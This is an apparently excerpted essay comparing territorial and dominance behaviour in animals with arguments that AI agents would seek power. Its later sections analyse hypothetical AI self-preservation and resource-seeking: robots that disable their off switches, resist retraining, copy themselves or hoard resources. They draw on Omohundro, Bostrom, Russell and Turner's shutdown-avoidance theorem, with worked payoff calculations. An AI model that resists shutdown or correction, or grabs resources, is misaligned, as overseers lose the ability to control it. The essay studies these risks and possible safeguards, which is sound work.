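Two predictions from resource defence theory failed. The researchers expected males to defend less effectively against more rivals but found no such effect, perhaps because there were never enough rivals to make a male give up. They also expected males to defend better food more strongly. In 2009 they raised the sugar concentration in some feeders from 20% to 35%. More rivals came to the sweeter feeders, but males were no better at keeping them away.

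The feeders also held far more food than any bird could drink, so under the upper threshold the males should have had little reason to defend them. Rousseu and colleagues suggest that territories may also help males to attract mates. This fits Armstrong's finding, in *Economics of Breeding Territoriality in Male Calliope Hummingbirds*, that food defence could not explain the territories of breeding males in a related species. Mates are also a limited resource, so these results do not refute the resource-competition view, but they make it harder to test. If an animal defends something it has plenty of, a researcher can always look for another resource that it lacks. The non-breeding sunbirds are stronger evidence because nectar was the main thing at stake and Gill and Wolf had measured it.

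### Why owners often keep what they have

An owner's losses from defending a resource, treated as fixed so far, depend on how rivals respond. The owner loses little if an intruder flees but may be injured if it fights back. Biologists study this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced this approach to the study of animal contests in 1973.

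In their best-known game, Hawk–Dove, two animals contest a prize worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury lowers its payoff by C. A Dove displays but retreats if the other attacks. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or be injured. Two Doves split the prize or each win it half the time. Despite the names, both strategies occur within one species. The table shows the average payoff to the animal in the left-hand column.

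| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C) / 2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V / 2 |

Suppose a share p of the population plays Hawk. Hawks and Doves then do equally well when

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2

which simplifies to p = V/C. If injuries cost more than the prize is worth, the population settles at that share of Hawks. With fewer of them, fighting pays because most opponents back down. With more, it leads to too many injuries. Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* uses the example of a prize worth 2 and an injury costing 10, which gives 20% Hawks. Every animal then gets 0.8 per contest on average, although each would get 1 if all of them played Dove. Some fighting persists even though it leaves everyone worse off, because a lone Hawk among Doves would get 2.

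The result changes if the animals can tell who got there first. Maynard Smith (1989) explained in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* that a visible difference between contestants, such as one being the owner, can settle a dispute without a fight. Suppose every animal fights when it is the owner and retreats when it is the intruder, and each is the owner half the time. With the same numbers, each averages 1 per contest and nobody gets hurt. An animal that always fought would average −1, because half the time it would face an owner that fought back. An animal that always retreated from a fight would average 0.5. Both do worse than animals that follow the convention, so the convention, which biologists call "Bourgeois", is stable.

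The opposite convention, in which owners yield to intruders, is also stable in this simple model. The University of Helsinki's *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) calls it the "Paradoxical" strategy and gives the example of a social spider that gives up its web. The threat of a damaging fight keeps either convention in place. Peaceful neighbours may therefore still care about control. In a population of Bourgeois animals, every owner has exclusive use of its territory and would fight to keep it, but an observer might never see a fight.

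In this game, fighting becomes more common as the harm from losing decreases. If the prize outweighs the harm from an injury, the stable result is that everyone fights. An AI agent that someone can restore from a backup may have less to lose than a sunbird, which cannot recover from death. But designers or other agents may also be able to impose penalties that animals do not face.

Dubois, Giraldeau and Grant (2003), in *Resource defense in a group-foraging context*, point out that cost-benefit models and game theory make very different predictions about how aggression within groups changes with food and the number of competitors. In both, animals can fight without valuing rank, but neither alone is enough to predict how much they will fight.

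### One solitary spider in two habitats

The ecologist Susan Riechert tested these ideas on the funnel-web spider *Agelenopsis aperta*, which lives alone in the deserts of the American Southwest. It builds a flat web with a funnel at one side, where it hides and waits for insects. A good site offers prey and shelter from the heat, and spiders compete for these sites.

Riechert compared two populations of the same solitary spider species, one in dry grassland in New Mexico, where good web sites are scarce, and one in streamside woodland in Arizona, where sites and prey are plentiful. The grassland spiders defended larger territories and escalated their contests further. Because both populations are solitary, differences in group living cannot explain this, but scarcity can, since a grassland spider that loses its web may not find another good site.

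The difference was partly inherited. Spiders raised in the laboratory kept their population's typical behaviour even though they had never experienced the habitat it suited. The streamside spiders also fought more than game theory predicted for a place with so many good sites, possibly because they interbred with spiders from drier areas nearby. So scarcity seems to have shaped the spiders' behaviour over many generations, and not just through individuals working out what a web was worth. This supports the view that competition can produce exclusion without sociality, but the role of inheritance is also the main difficulty in applying the view to machines.

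### Whether the argument carries over to machines

These models assume that more than one agent wants the same rival resource, meaning that one agent's use leaves less for the others. Electricity and computing time are rival resources, but a published proof is not, because any number of agents can use it at once. The models also assume that an agent can keep others away from the resource with reasonable effort, and that natural selection has favoured animals whose behaviour brings a net benefit. They do not include a drive for status, a group or any lasting relationship.

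Competition can still lead to domination if the loser cannot leave. Oldfield and colleagues note that territorial behaviour may turn into a dominance hierarchy when space is limited and competitors have to stay inside a territory as subordinates. A sunbird that loses a contest can usually fly to other flowers, but people and AI systems that depend on the same power grid may not be able to separate as easily.

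The main objection is that selection gave these animals a motive to fight, which an AI need not share. A sunbird chases intruders because it inherited a nervous system that makes it do so in roughly the circumstances where chasing benefited its ancestors, not because it calculates kilocalories. Oldfield and colleagues review evidence that a brain circuit using the hormone vasopressin, or its equivalent in other vertebrates, is linked to territorial behaviour in males of many species. They think it probably helps animals learn about and remember other individuals. If so, some of the brain circuitry for defending a territory is social even in animals that live alone, and an engineer could leave it out of an AI. Riechert's spiders strengthen the objection, because they kept fighting in a habitat where fighting often did not benefit them.

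Supporters of this view reply that the same payoffs would reward a learner, since the Hawk–Dove calculation doesn't involve genes. If agents repeat whatever earned them more, fighting will become more common whenever it earns more than retreating, just as it does when successful animals leave more offspring. For example, Perolat and colleagues' apple-collecting agent with the beam learned to hold a territory without any evolved motive to fight.

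The doves may have learned to adjust their aggression, which changed within days or weeks of a change in how the seed arrived. That is far too fast for natural selection. But Goldberg and colleagues had not marked the harbour doves individually, so more aggressive birds may have moved in when the seed became worth defending. Even if the same birds did adjust, they may have been following a flexible rule that had evolved.

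Learning also has requirements that the simple models leave out. The agent has to try excluding others at least once, or be able to predict the result, and the benefit has to count toward what its training rewards. Even evolution does not always produce defence when a resource is scarce. Hinsch, Pen and Komdeur modelled how animals with non-aggressive ancestors might begin to defend an area, and found that the details of their assumptions greatly affected the costs and benefits. So the reply shows that a machine could acquire territorial behaviour without an evolved motive, but not that it usually would.

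If this reply is right and exclusion is a response to payoffs, removing social drives will not be enough to prevent it, but changing the payoffs might be. Designers could make agents lose more by excluding others, or give each agent a large enough share that it has little to gain from taking more. The second approach works on sunbirds because a sunbird can use only so much nectar. In the example with four animals, there is an upper threshold of 36 units only because each animal can use no more than 12. If an animal could always use more, defending the food would be better than sharing it at any amount above 4 units.

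## What solitary animals do

LeCun's main example of a clever animal with no desire to dominate is the orangutan, so his view should at least hold for orangutans. They are an imperfect test of it because, although adults mostly travel and feed alone, their ranges overlap, and females spend their lives among the same neighbours, many of them relatives. Biologists often call orangutans "semi-solitary". Still, researchers have followed wild orangutans long enough to describe what happens when they meet.

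### Orangutan males

Adult male orangutans are either flanged or unflanged. Flanged males have large cheek pads, called flanges, and a throat sac that they use to make loud "long calls". Unflanged males have neither and are usually smaller, but they can still father young. Many males stay unflanged for ten years or more before they develop flanges, and the change is permanent.

Flanged male orangutans never associate and are hostile when they meet, according to Dunkel, Arora and colleagues (2013), who compared a population on Sumatra with one on Borneo in *Variation in developmental arrest among male orangutans*. In *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk*, Knott, Scott and colleagues (2019) found that 81% of the males they had followed for at least five days at Gunung Palung, a national park on Borneo, had wounds from other orangutans. Some males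 at the site had lost an eye or had deep wounds on their backs.

Wounds and scars can build up over many years, so the 81% figure doesn't measure how often males fight, and they may not fight often. Scott, Banes and colleagues saw only six interactions between flanged males in more than 3,400 hours of observing them at the same park (*Flanged males have higher reproductive success in a completely wild orangutan population*, 2024).

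Fighting alone does not amount to domination, but unflanged male orangutans do yield to flanged ones. Scott and colleagues looked at cases in which a second male approached a male that was already with a female. Unflanged males lost their place beside the female in 60% of these encounters. Flanged males lost theirs in 10%, and never to an unflanged male. Displacement could also happen without aggression.

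The stability of dominance among flanged males differs by island. van Noordwijk, LaBarge and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive success of Bornean orangutan males*, studied males at Tuanan, another site on Borneo, for 15 years. Dominance between flanged males there could change within a short time, possibly because rivals met too rarely to form a stable order. On Sumatra, a single flanged male can stay dominant in an area for years. Dunkel and colleagues explain that if a lower-ranking flanged male there calls, he attracts the dominant male as well as females and is likely to be chased away, but if he stays silent, he has little chance of finding a mate.

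This contradicts LeCun's claim that orangutans have no drive to dominate, at least if we judge drives by behaviour. The evidence also suggests that dominance depends on how often orangutans meet. Sumatran orangutans live at higher densities than Bornean ones, are more social, and have more stable dominance relations. The islands differ in other ways, including how much food the forest provides, so more frequent contact may not be the only cause.

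Males also control females by force. Kralick's *No More Sneaking Around* (2026) traces how biologists' descriptions of this behaviour have changed. Early field researchers took unflanged males for adolescents and contrasted their "sneak and rape" strategy with the "consort and combat" strategy of adults. Later work showed that some unflanged males were in their thirties, and that both types of male mate with and without force. In a 1985 study, small males forced 144 of 151 matings and large males forced 13 of 28. Biologists now more often say that flanged males "sit, call, and wait" while unflanged males "go, search, and find", though Kralick notes that flanged males also travel widely to look for females.

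Kralick examined 124 publications and found that the older description of orangutans is still used mainly outside primatology, in writing about the evolution of human male aggression. People who cite orangutans in arguments about human nature or AI may therefore be relying on an outdated description. In the newer one, force is a tactic that any male may use, depending on the circumstances.

Living alone may even make this kind of control easier. Knott and colleagues note that a female orangutan rarely has other adults nearby who could help her, and they give this semi-solitary life as one reason forced mating is so common in the species. A single forced mating overrides the female's choice, but it is not domination as defined here, because it may never be repeated.

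Kralick also notes that flanged males fight and badly injure each other without necessarily holding territories. A male's range can reach 4,000 hectares, probably too much forest for one animal to patrol. By the cost-benefit rule for defence, we would expect him to compete for females when he meets them instead of keeping rivals out of the whole area, and he seems to do so.

### Evidence on LeCun's side

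Female orangutans fit LeCun's description much better. Knott and colleagues recorded only 97 incidents of aggression between females in 7,041 follows, and none involved physical contact. In three decades of research at Gunung Palung, they knew of only one wounded female, who had lost part of a foot around the time her young infant disappeared. Nobody saw the attack, but they concluded that a male had most likely attacked her to kill the infant, because of the size of the bite and the presence of a male new to the area.

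Researchers have recorded one case of a female orangutan dying after another female attacked her. At Tuanan, a young female attacked an older resident with whom she had clashed repeatedly, and an unflanged male joined in and inflicted the worst injuries. Knott and colleagues report that the researchers who described the attack thought the young female could not have killed her alone, and that the victim died because she could not escape two attackers at once. The killing shows that female orangutans can be dangerous to each other, and that an ally makes an attacker much more dangerous.

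Dominance also brings males less benefit than biologists once assumed. Van Noordwijk and colleagues used DNA to identify the fathers of 21 young orangutans and found that only 10 of the 50 males tested had sired them. They had seen too few contests to rank the males, so they used long calls as a rough sign of a male's confidence. They had enough data to compare the father's calling with that of other flanged males for four of the periods when females conceived. The father called most in two of the four. But fathers spent more time than other males in the home ranges of the females whose young they sired.

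Scott and colleagues similarly found that a male called Senja fathered an infant, while Codet, a male who outranked him, fathered none that they knew of in the same period. But both studies have small samples, and contests may still matter a great deal. Of the infants born during the Tuanan study, all ten whose father's type was known had flanged fathers, and flanged males can reliably displace unflanged ones. In the Max Planck Society's *Orangutan male success*, the biologist Carel van Schaik concludes that dominance works for flanged males "but only up to a point".

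Winning contests does not guarantee offspring, which may help explain why most kinds of orangutan contest are rare, but males may still have an interest in winning. LeCun's claim still holds in a weaker form, which is that animals that rarely meet rarely dominate each other.

A defender of the social-evolution view could reply that orangutan males inherited their aggression from more social ancestors. Makuya and colleagues cite research suggesting that the earliest primates lived in pairs, and that solitary living in mammals often evolved later. If this is right, a solitary species may still have drives that evolved when its ancestors were social. But LeCun could not reply this way without giving up his own argument about orangutans.

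### Red squirrels and their stores

The North American red squirrel is a better example of control in a solitary animal. Each adult defends its own midden, and a juvenile that enters winter without a territory generally dies. A young squirrel has to find a vacant territory or take one over, although mothers sometimes leave theirs to a grown offspring. Defending a midden can therefore be worthwhile even if it takes a lot of effort.

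Storing food also changes when defence is worthwhile. In the earlier example of four animals at a patch of food, defence stopped being worthwhile at 36 units because each animal could use only 12. If each could store food and eventually eat 120 units, keeping the others out would be worthwhile until the patch held 468 units, assuming defence took the same effort. In reality it would take more effort, because the animal would have to guard its store for longer. But an animal that can hoard can use far more food than it needs today, so abundance is less likely to make it share.

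Hoarding also gives other animals something to steal, and it gathers scattered cones into piles that are easier to guard. Controlling a resource can therefore lead an animal to exclude others from it.

Red squirrels have some social life. Erin Siracusa and colleagues reported in 2021 that squirrels survived and bred better when they had familiar neighbours, but living near relatives made no such difference. The "dear enemy" effect may be part of the reason. Even so, these neighbours keep out of each other's territory, and neither has to obey the other. A squirrel that loses a contest for a midden has to go elsewhere, so the winner gains food without gaining a subordinate.

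### A crab that blocks its door

In pea crabs, the usual explanation may have cause and effect reversed. *Tunicotheres moseri* is a tiny crab that lives inside a sea squirt, a soft, bag-shaped animal that filters seawater. The sea squirt probably gives it food and protection from fish. *Territoriality and Conflict Avoidance Explain Asociality (Solitariness) of the Endosymbiotic Pea Crab* (Ambrosio and Baeza, 2016) describes a survey of 482 sea squirts from Tampa Bay, Florida. Of the sea squirts that had crabs, 71% had only one, nearly always a female.

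Researchers tested whether crabs live alone because residents keep others out. Searching crabs took about 4 hours on average to start entering an empty sea squirt but about 16 hours for an occupied one. Residents normally sat near the bottom of the chamber, but in the few cases the researchers checked when an intruder was present, the resident had moved up to just inside the entrance, apparently to block it.

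The defence was not very effective, since 38 of 42 intruders got in within a day. The crabs also didn't fight when the researchers put two of them beside a single empty host. Avoidance seems to explain much of why they live alone. When adult females could choose between an empty host and an occupied one, 33 chose the empty one and 8 chose the occupied one. Newly released young also preferred water that had held empty hosts to water from occupied ones. Ambrosio and Baeza conclude that the crabs live alone partly because residents defend their hosts and partly because newcomers avoid occupied ones.

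If so, exclusion helps make these crabs solitary rather than resulting from group life. Comparisons with related species suggest that the host also affects whether crabs live alone. Earlier research by Baeza and Martin Thiel found that crabs on small, simple hosts such as sea anemones tend to be solitary and territorial, while crabs on large, complicated hosts such as sea urchins live in groups and do not defend their hosts. This fits the cost-benefit rule, since a small host is easier to guard. In one species that lives on anemones, crabs can lose their claws in fights.

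A pea crab is closer than an orangutan to an agent with no social life, and no one would say it wants prestige. But like the sunbirds, it evolved by natural selection.

### Solitary animals that tolerate company

Bush Karoo rats, by contrast, live alone because the young are inclined to disperse and have little attraction to company, Makuya and colleagues concluded, and other rats don't have to drive them away. To test whether aggression drives the rats apart, the researchers put pairs of them in a neutral arena. They ran 143 tests, some between mothers and their offspring and the rest between neighbouring females. They had expected to have to stop fights regularly when unrelated females met, but they never had to stop one. Mothers also stayed friendly towards daughters that had already moved out.

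The rats were less tolerant at home. In a second experiment, the researchers placed a caged neighbour 30 centimetres from a resident female's lodge, the pile of sticks she lives in. Residents attacked sooner and charged at the cage more often when the neighbour was unrelated to them. They were more aggressive in the breeding season, when food is plentiful and more lodges are empty, so Makuya and colleagues think that females are mainly protecting their young. Both experiments used neighbours, and strangers might have provoked more aggression.

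A neutral arena contains nothing to defend, so low aggression there fits the resource-competition view as well as it fits the social one. Makuya and colleagues cite similar behaviour in Arctic ground squirrels and grey squirrels, whose females defend the area around their nests but share feeding grounds. Group-living striped mice at the same South African site were highly aggressive to unrelated mice in similar tests, which counts against the expectation that solitary animals are fiercer.

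Solitary carnivores can be tolerant too. Makuya and Schradin cite a study of the weasel family (mustelids) by Twining and colleagues, which used images from remote cameras around the world. According to Makuya and colleagues, solitary mustelids commonly meet without aggression.

Mark Elbroch and colleagues reported in 2017 that pumas in the Yellowstone region often fed together at a kill, and that a puma was more likely to tolerate another that had tolerated it before. A large carcass may be more than one puma can eat quickly, so a puma can lose little by sharing it. The other puma may also return the favour later, which makes sharing more worthwhile for animals that will meet again. Repeated meetings can therefore support cooperation as well as domination.

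These cases are evidence against the idea that a solitary animal will always try to control others. They are weaker evidence against the claim that it will do so when it has something worth defending, but researchers can easily save that claim by deciding afterwards what was worth defending. To avoid this, they need to specify the resource before they test the animal, as Makuya and colleagues did when they predicted more aggression at the lodge.

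### Killing in 1,024 mammal species

Comparing many species helps guard against choosing examples to suit an argument. Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, collected records of more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species, about a fifth of all mammals. For each species, they calculated the percentage of deaths caused by members of the same species and classified the species as social or solitary, and as territorial or not.

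They could not simply compare averages, because related species are not independent pieces of evidence. If ten species of ground squirrel are all territorial and violent, they may all have inherited both traits from one ancestor. The researchers therefore used a phylogenetic regression, which takes account of how closely species are related. In simplified form, the model is

ln[s / (1 − s)] = a + b × territorial + c × social + d × (territorial × social) + error

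where s is the share of deaths caused by the same species, and "territorial" and "social" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds that a death was such a killing. The model expects the errors of two species to be more alike the more evolutionary history they share. A quantity called λ measures how strongly relatives resemble each other, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for as much as we would expect if the trait had drifted at random down the family tree. For lethal violence, λ was about 0.6, so ancestry mattered but species could also diverge. Chimpanzees and bonobos, for example, are close relatives with very different levels of killing.

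Territorial species had more lethal violence than non-territorial ones, and social species had more than solitary ones. Both effects were statistically significant, but the interaction, d, was not, so there was no sign that either trait mattered only in species that had the other. For example, if territoriality doubled the odds of a killing and sociality raised them by half, then with no interaction, a species with both traits would have three times the odds of a species with neither.

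Killing was rare. Gómez and colleagues found records of it in almost 40% of the species, and it accounted for an average of 0.30% of deaths (standard error 0.19). When they divided the species by sociality and territoriality, each of the four groups contained between 195 and 313 species and averaged less than 1% of deaths. The average was highest for species that were both social and territorial and lowest for those that were neither. Why Evolution Is True's *The evolutionary level of human violence* (2016) interprets the graph of these averages as showing a bigger difference for territoriality than for sociality. Some species were far above the average. National Geographic's *Bonobos fighting* (2016) gives figures from the study of about 8% for hyenas and 10% for yellow mongooses.

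This result partly supports both views. Group life goes with more killing, as the social-evolution view predicts, but territoriality makes a separate difference. The effect of group life may also have little to do with social drives. One of the researchers told Pacific Standard, for *The Nature of Human Violence*, that social animals are in constant contact and territorial ones have neighbours, and that both create opportunities for conflict. Animals that meet more often have more chances to kill each other, even if they are no more inclined to do so. The data cannot separate this explanation from one based on social drives.

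### Why killing is a poor measure of control

Gómez and colleagues studied lethal violence, which overlaps only partly with control-seeking. Their count includes infanticide and fights over mates, but also cannibalism, accidental injuries and the deaths of abandoned young, even though a mother that abandons her young is not trying to control anything.

The count also misses most successful control. A squirrel can keep its midden without killing intruders by calling at them, and a flanged orangutan can displace a rival without killing him, just by arriving. If every animal yields to the strongest, there may be fewer deaths than in a group where dominance is still in dispute.

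*Origins of violence*, a 2026 comparison of primate species, reports that different kinds of lethal aggression tended to evolve together, but that mild aggression was only weakly correlated with them. Animals that constantly threaten each other may therefore seldom kill, and infanticide may sometimes occur even in a species that is usually calm.

The measure is also a share of deaths, not a rate of killing, so a population can look more violent without any change in its behaviour. If 100 animals die in a year and 2 of them are killed by members of their own population, the share is 2%. If people then remove the population's predators and only 40 animals die the next year, another 2 such killings would make up 5%.

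Domination may sometimes kill subordinates without fatal wounds. *Killing behaviors in rodents* describes laboratory rat colonies in which 58% of the subordinate males died within four months. Many had no wounds bad enough to have killed them, and researchers suspect that the stress of living under dominant males shortened their lives. In the wild, subordinate males might have been able to leave.

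### Which kinds of control need group life

| Kind of control-seeking | In animals that live alone | Effect of group life or closer contact |
|---|---|---|
| Resource control | Red squirrels store cones | No clear increase in this evidence |
| Exclusion | Red squirrels guard middens, pea crabs block entrances and bush Karoo rats charge at neighbours near their lodges | Can increase, but depends on what there is to defend |
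| Domination | Flanged male orangutans displace unflanged ones, and some Sumatran males stay dominant for years | Probably more stable, and harder to escape |
| Self-preservation | Pea crabs shelter inside hosts that probably protect them from fish | No clear increase in this evidence |

All four kinds of control-seeking occur in animals that live alone. Resource control and self-preservation depend least on having others around, and pea crabs suggest that excluding others can even prevent a group from forming.

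Domination has the strongest connection with social life. Allies can strengthen it, as in the killing at Tuanan, and so can confinement, as in the rat colonies. But domination depends on repeated contact, which does not require group living. Orangutans with overlapping ranges can meet the same rival for years while spending most of their time alone.

When solitary animals rarely meet, their behavior is weaker evidence of what they want. If two male Bornean orangutans meet only once in several months, and each may have gained or lost weight in the meantime, they can hardly maintain a stable hierarchy even if each wants to dominate the other. If the same males met every day, one might dominate the other far more.

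## The view that having a goal is enough

Every animal in the field studies had rivals, even if it seldom met them, and had inherited its motives from ancestors that survived. On the third view, control-seeking requires neither rivals nor inherited motives. An agent alone in its world, with no feelings about its own survival, would still have a reason to keep operating and gather resources if doing so helped it reach its goal.

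### The chess robot

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, set out this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He predicted that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The main example in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Being turned off would be very bad by the robot's standards, because it could play no more chess. Omohundro expected such a robot to resist, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. He later wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the logic, although some people at his lectures had objected furiously.

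The case for gathering resources is similar, because space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the chess robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It might also spread copies of itself, so that losing one would matter less.

Omohundro also expected AI systems to protect their goals. Suppose someone changed an agent that loves books into one that wants to burn them. The new agent would work against what the old one valued, so the old one would have a reason to prevent the change.

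The chess program on a phone does none of this, because it only chooses among legal moves and has no information about the phone's battery or its owner. The argument applies only to a system that can predict what would happen if someone switched it off and can act on that prediction. Omohundro also assumed that advanced systems would come to behave like the rational agents of economics, which rank outcomes consistently and choose whatever has the best expected result. He argued that inconsistency is wasteful and that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to remove it. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles.

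Bostrom developed the argument but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that willpower has to hold back. He pointed out that nobody would say people have a drive to file their tax returns. They file because not filing would interfere with other things they want. In the same way, an AI could protect itself without anything resembling a survival instinct.

Bostrom argued that for software, which can make exact copies of itself, keeping the same goal may matter more than keeping the same body. An AI might therefore not care about surviving as such. It might accept being replaced by a successor that shared its goal but resist a successor with a different goal.

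Bostrom also argued that an AI without a "competitive social world" would not stop gathering resources once it had a modest amount. People accumulate wealth largely for social reasons, such as gaining status, mates and influence, but he reasoned that an AI could always use more resources to think faster, run for longer, make backups or build defences. Even an AI that cared about only one small region of space could use material from elsewhere to protect it.

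Bostrom allowed exceptions. An agent may not gain enough to justify the effort if it lacks easy ways to collect and use resources, or if rivals of similar power have already claimed them. In his argument, rivals can therefore be a reason for an agent to stop expanding, whereas in the resource-competition view they are its reason to keep others out.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith responds to the objection that humans desire power because of our evolutionary history. He replies that the argument for power-seeking in AI is based on what is useful for pursuing goals, not on how humans behave. He takes more seriously a stronger version of the objection, which is that evolution did not select for creatures that leave power alone, whereas developers can try to build AI that does, and might find it fairly easy.

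### The coffee robot in numbers

Russell's coffee robot illustrates the argument with simple arithmetic. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for delivering a coffee and nothing for anything else. A person will switch it off on the way with probability *p*, but the robot can first disable the switch, which always works and takes no time. Its expected score is 10 × (1 − *p*) if it leaves the switch alone and 10 if it disables the switch, so disabling the switch is better whenever *p* is above zero.

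Russell said this holds for any probability "however small", but that is true only if disabling the switch has no drawback for the robot. If disabling it delays the coffee by one step and the robot's discount factor is 0.99, the coffee is worth 9.9 instead of 10. The robot then leaves the switch alone unless the chance of shutdown is above 1%.

LeCun's answer was to add a safeguard to the objective, just as engineers put brakes in cars. The simplest safeguard is a penalty for disabling the switch.

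| Chance of shutdown | Leave the switch alone | Disable it, no penalty | Disable it, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 10 | 9 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 9 |

A penalty of 1 is enough when shutdown is unlikely, but it fails when the chance of shutdown is above 10%, which is also when people are most likely to have a good reason to use the switch. A penalty of more than 10 would work at any probability, because the robot can't lose more than the coffee. So for this robot, LeCun is right that a simple term in the objective solves the problem.

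The right penalty is harder to find for a machine with more at stake, because the designer has to know the most it could ever gain by staying on. The penalty also covers only the actions the designer thought of, so this robot could still lock the kitchen door behind it without touching the switch. Richard Mallah, who also took part in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, objected that there are too many such caveats to write them all into an objective.

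Russell's own answer was that people already build machines with the wrong objectives "all the time". His examples included Facebook, which pursued clicks, and fossil fuel companies, which he saw as machines for maximising profit. He saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance and installing it. LeCun proposed letting people retrain part of a machine's objective when problems appear. But if *p* is the chance that someone changes the robot's goal from coffee to tea, the calculation is the same as before, so the robot also has a reason to prevent the retraining.

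LeCun had also argued that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. Bostrom had already considered a similar case, an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still use more resources to check the count again and again. Suppose the coffee robot gets 10 points for delivering the coffee, is 99% sure that it has done so, and could fix any mistake it found by checking. The first check is then worth 0.1 points. If that check reduces the doubt to 0.01%, a second is worth only 0.001. Even a small penalty for effort, such as 0.01 points per check, would make the robot stop after the first. Limited goals therefore help a lot, as LeCun thought, provided that the agent is penalized for effort.

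### A robot that is unsure what people want

Russell prefers to make the machine uncertain about its objective. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he wants machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, which they do not know at first and must learn from what people do. In slides that the Future of Life Institute published in 2019, he presents a model in which such a robot has a positive incentive to let a person switch it off.

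Suppose the robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts immediately, the expected value is 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, and the person knows whether the action is good and switches the robot off when the action is bad, the expected value is 6, so the robot does best by letting the person control the switch.

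This incentive disappears if the person makes the wrong choice more than 40% of the time, because the robot then does better to act without waiting. It also disappears if the robot is certain the action is good. The robot then gains nothing by waiting, and does worse by waiting if the person might stop it by mistake.

In Russell's model, the robot lets a person switch it off because it treats the person as someone who knows something it doesn't. The model is an exception to the claim that any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. It also complicates the proposal to make AI safe by making it less social, because a robot that responded to people only as it would to weather or traffic would not have this reason to accept shutdown.

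### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Bostrom's thesis refers vaguely to "a wide range" of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made the claim precise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They described an agent's world using states, actions, rewards and a discount factor γ, as in the can-collecting robot example. They then fixed the world and asked which actions would be best under many different reward functions, rather than looking for the best policy under one. A reward function here is a list that gives each state a reward.

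They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measured it with a quantity they called POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the state the agent is in.
- R is a reward function drawn at random from some chosen distribution, and R(s) is the reward it gives for being in state s.
- V\*(s, γ) is the optimal value, or the largest total discounted reward that an agent starting in s could expect under R.
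- Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, because the agent is already there and can't do anything about it.
- E means the average over all the reward functions that might be drawn.
- (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one lasting outcome, or stay on and choose one of three others. Each of the four outcomes has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent is so patient (γ close to 1) that only the outcome it ends up in matters.

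Shutdown is best only if it has the highest reward of the four. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest, so shutdown is best one time in four and staying on is best three times in four. The POWER of being shut down is ½, the average of a single draw, and the POWER of being on is ¾, the average of the highest of three draws. The POWER of ¾ depends on the rewards being uniform, but staying on is best three times in four whenever all four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

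The example has only one agent, so nobody else presses the switch or wants what the agent wants. Shutdown is a state the agent can't leave, and the agent usually avoids it because most of the outcomes it might prefer require staying on. This depends on the agent caring about later rewards. An agent that cared only about the next step would compare the reward for being off with the reward for being on, and if both rewards were drawn from the same distribution, it would choose each half the time.

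Turner's informal account, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, includes an example from noughts and crosses in which the rewards are random and winning has no special value. From one position, five moves end the game immediately and a sixth leaves five final boards reachable. For a patient agent, the sixth move is best half the time, and each of the others is best 10% of the time. The opponent replies by a fixed rule, so the agent can treat it as part of the environment.

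### What "most reward functions" means

The result does not require random rewards. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0 to the four lasting outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and one of the other three outcomes gets it in the remaining 18.

Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. They say that most reward functions favour an action over an alternative when, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour that action as favour the alternative. If staying on leads to a copy of everything shutdown leads to, their proof pairs each reward function that favours shutdown with one that favours staying on, made by swapping the rewards of the matching states. No two reward functions get the same partner, so those favouring shutdown can never be in the majority.

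This method counts every arrangement equally, but designers do not choose rewards at random. A designer who wants a machine to accept shutdown can look for one of the 6 arrangements that favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements are more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They respond that it may still be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

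They prove two main results about options. The first concerns an action that opens up a copy of every option another action does, plus others. Under certain conditions, that action has higher POWER and is optimal for most reward functions, whatever the discount factor. Few environments have the symmetry this requires. The second result applies to more environments, but only to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Such agents tend to end up in whichever part of the world has the larger set of lasting outcomes.

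Pac-Man shows how this applies to survival. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on the "game over" screen forever, whereas surviving keeps thousands of other lasting patterns of play possible. The best policy for most reward functions therefore avoids immediate death, even though most of these functions look nothing like Pac-Man's usual score.

However, the action that leads to higher POWER is not always optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses between a state with POWER of ¾ and one with POWER of ⅔, and the first is the better choice for only a third of reward functions. Similarly, driving to an airport puts more destinations within reach, but it is a detour for someone visiting a neighbour.

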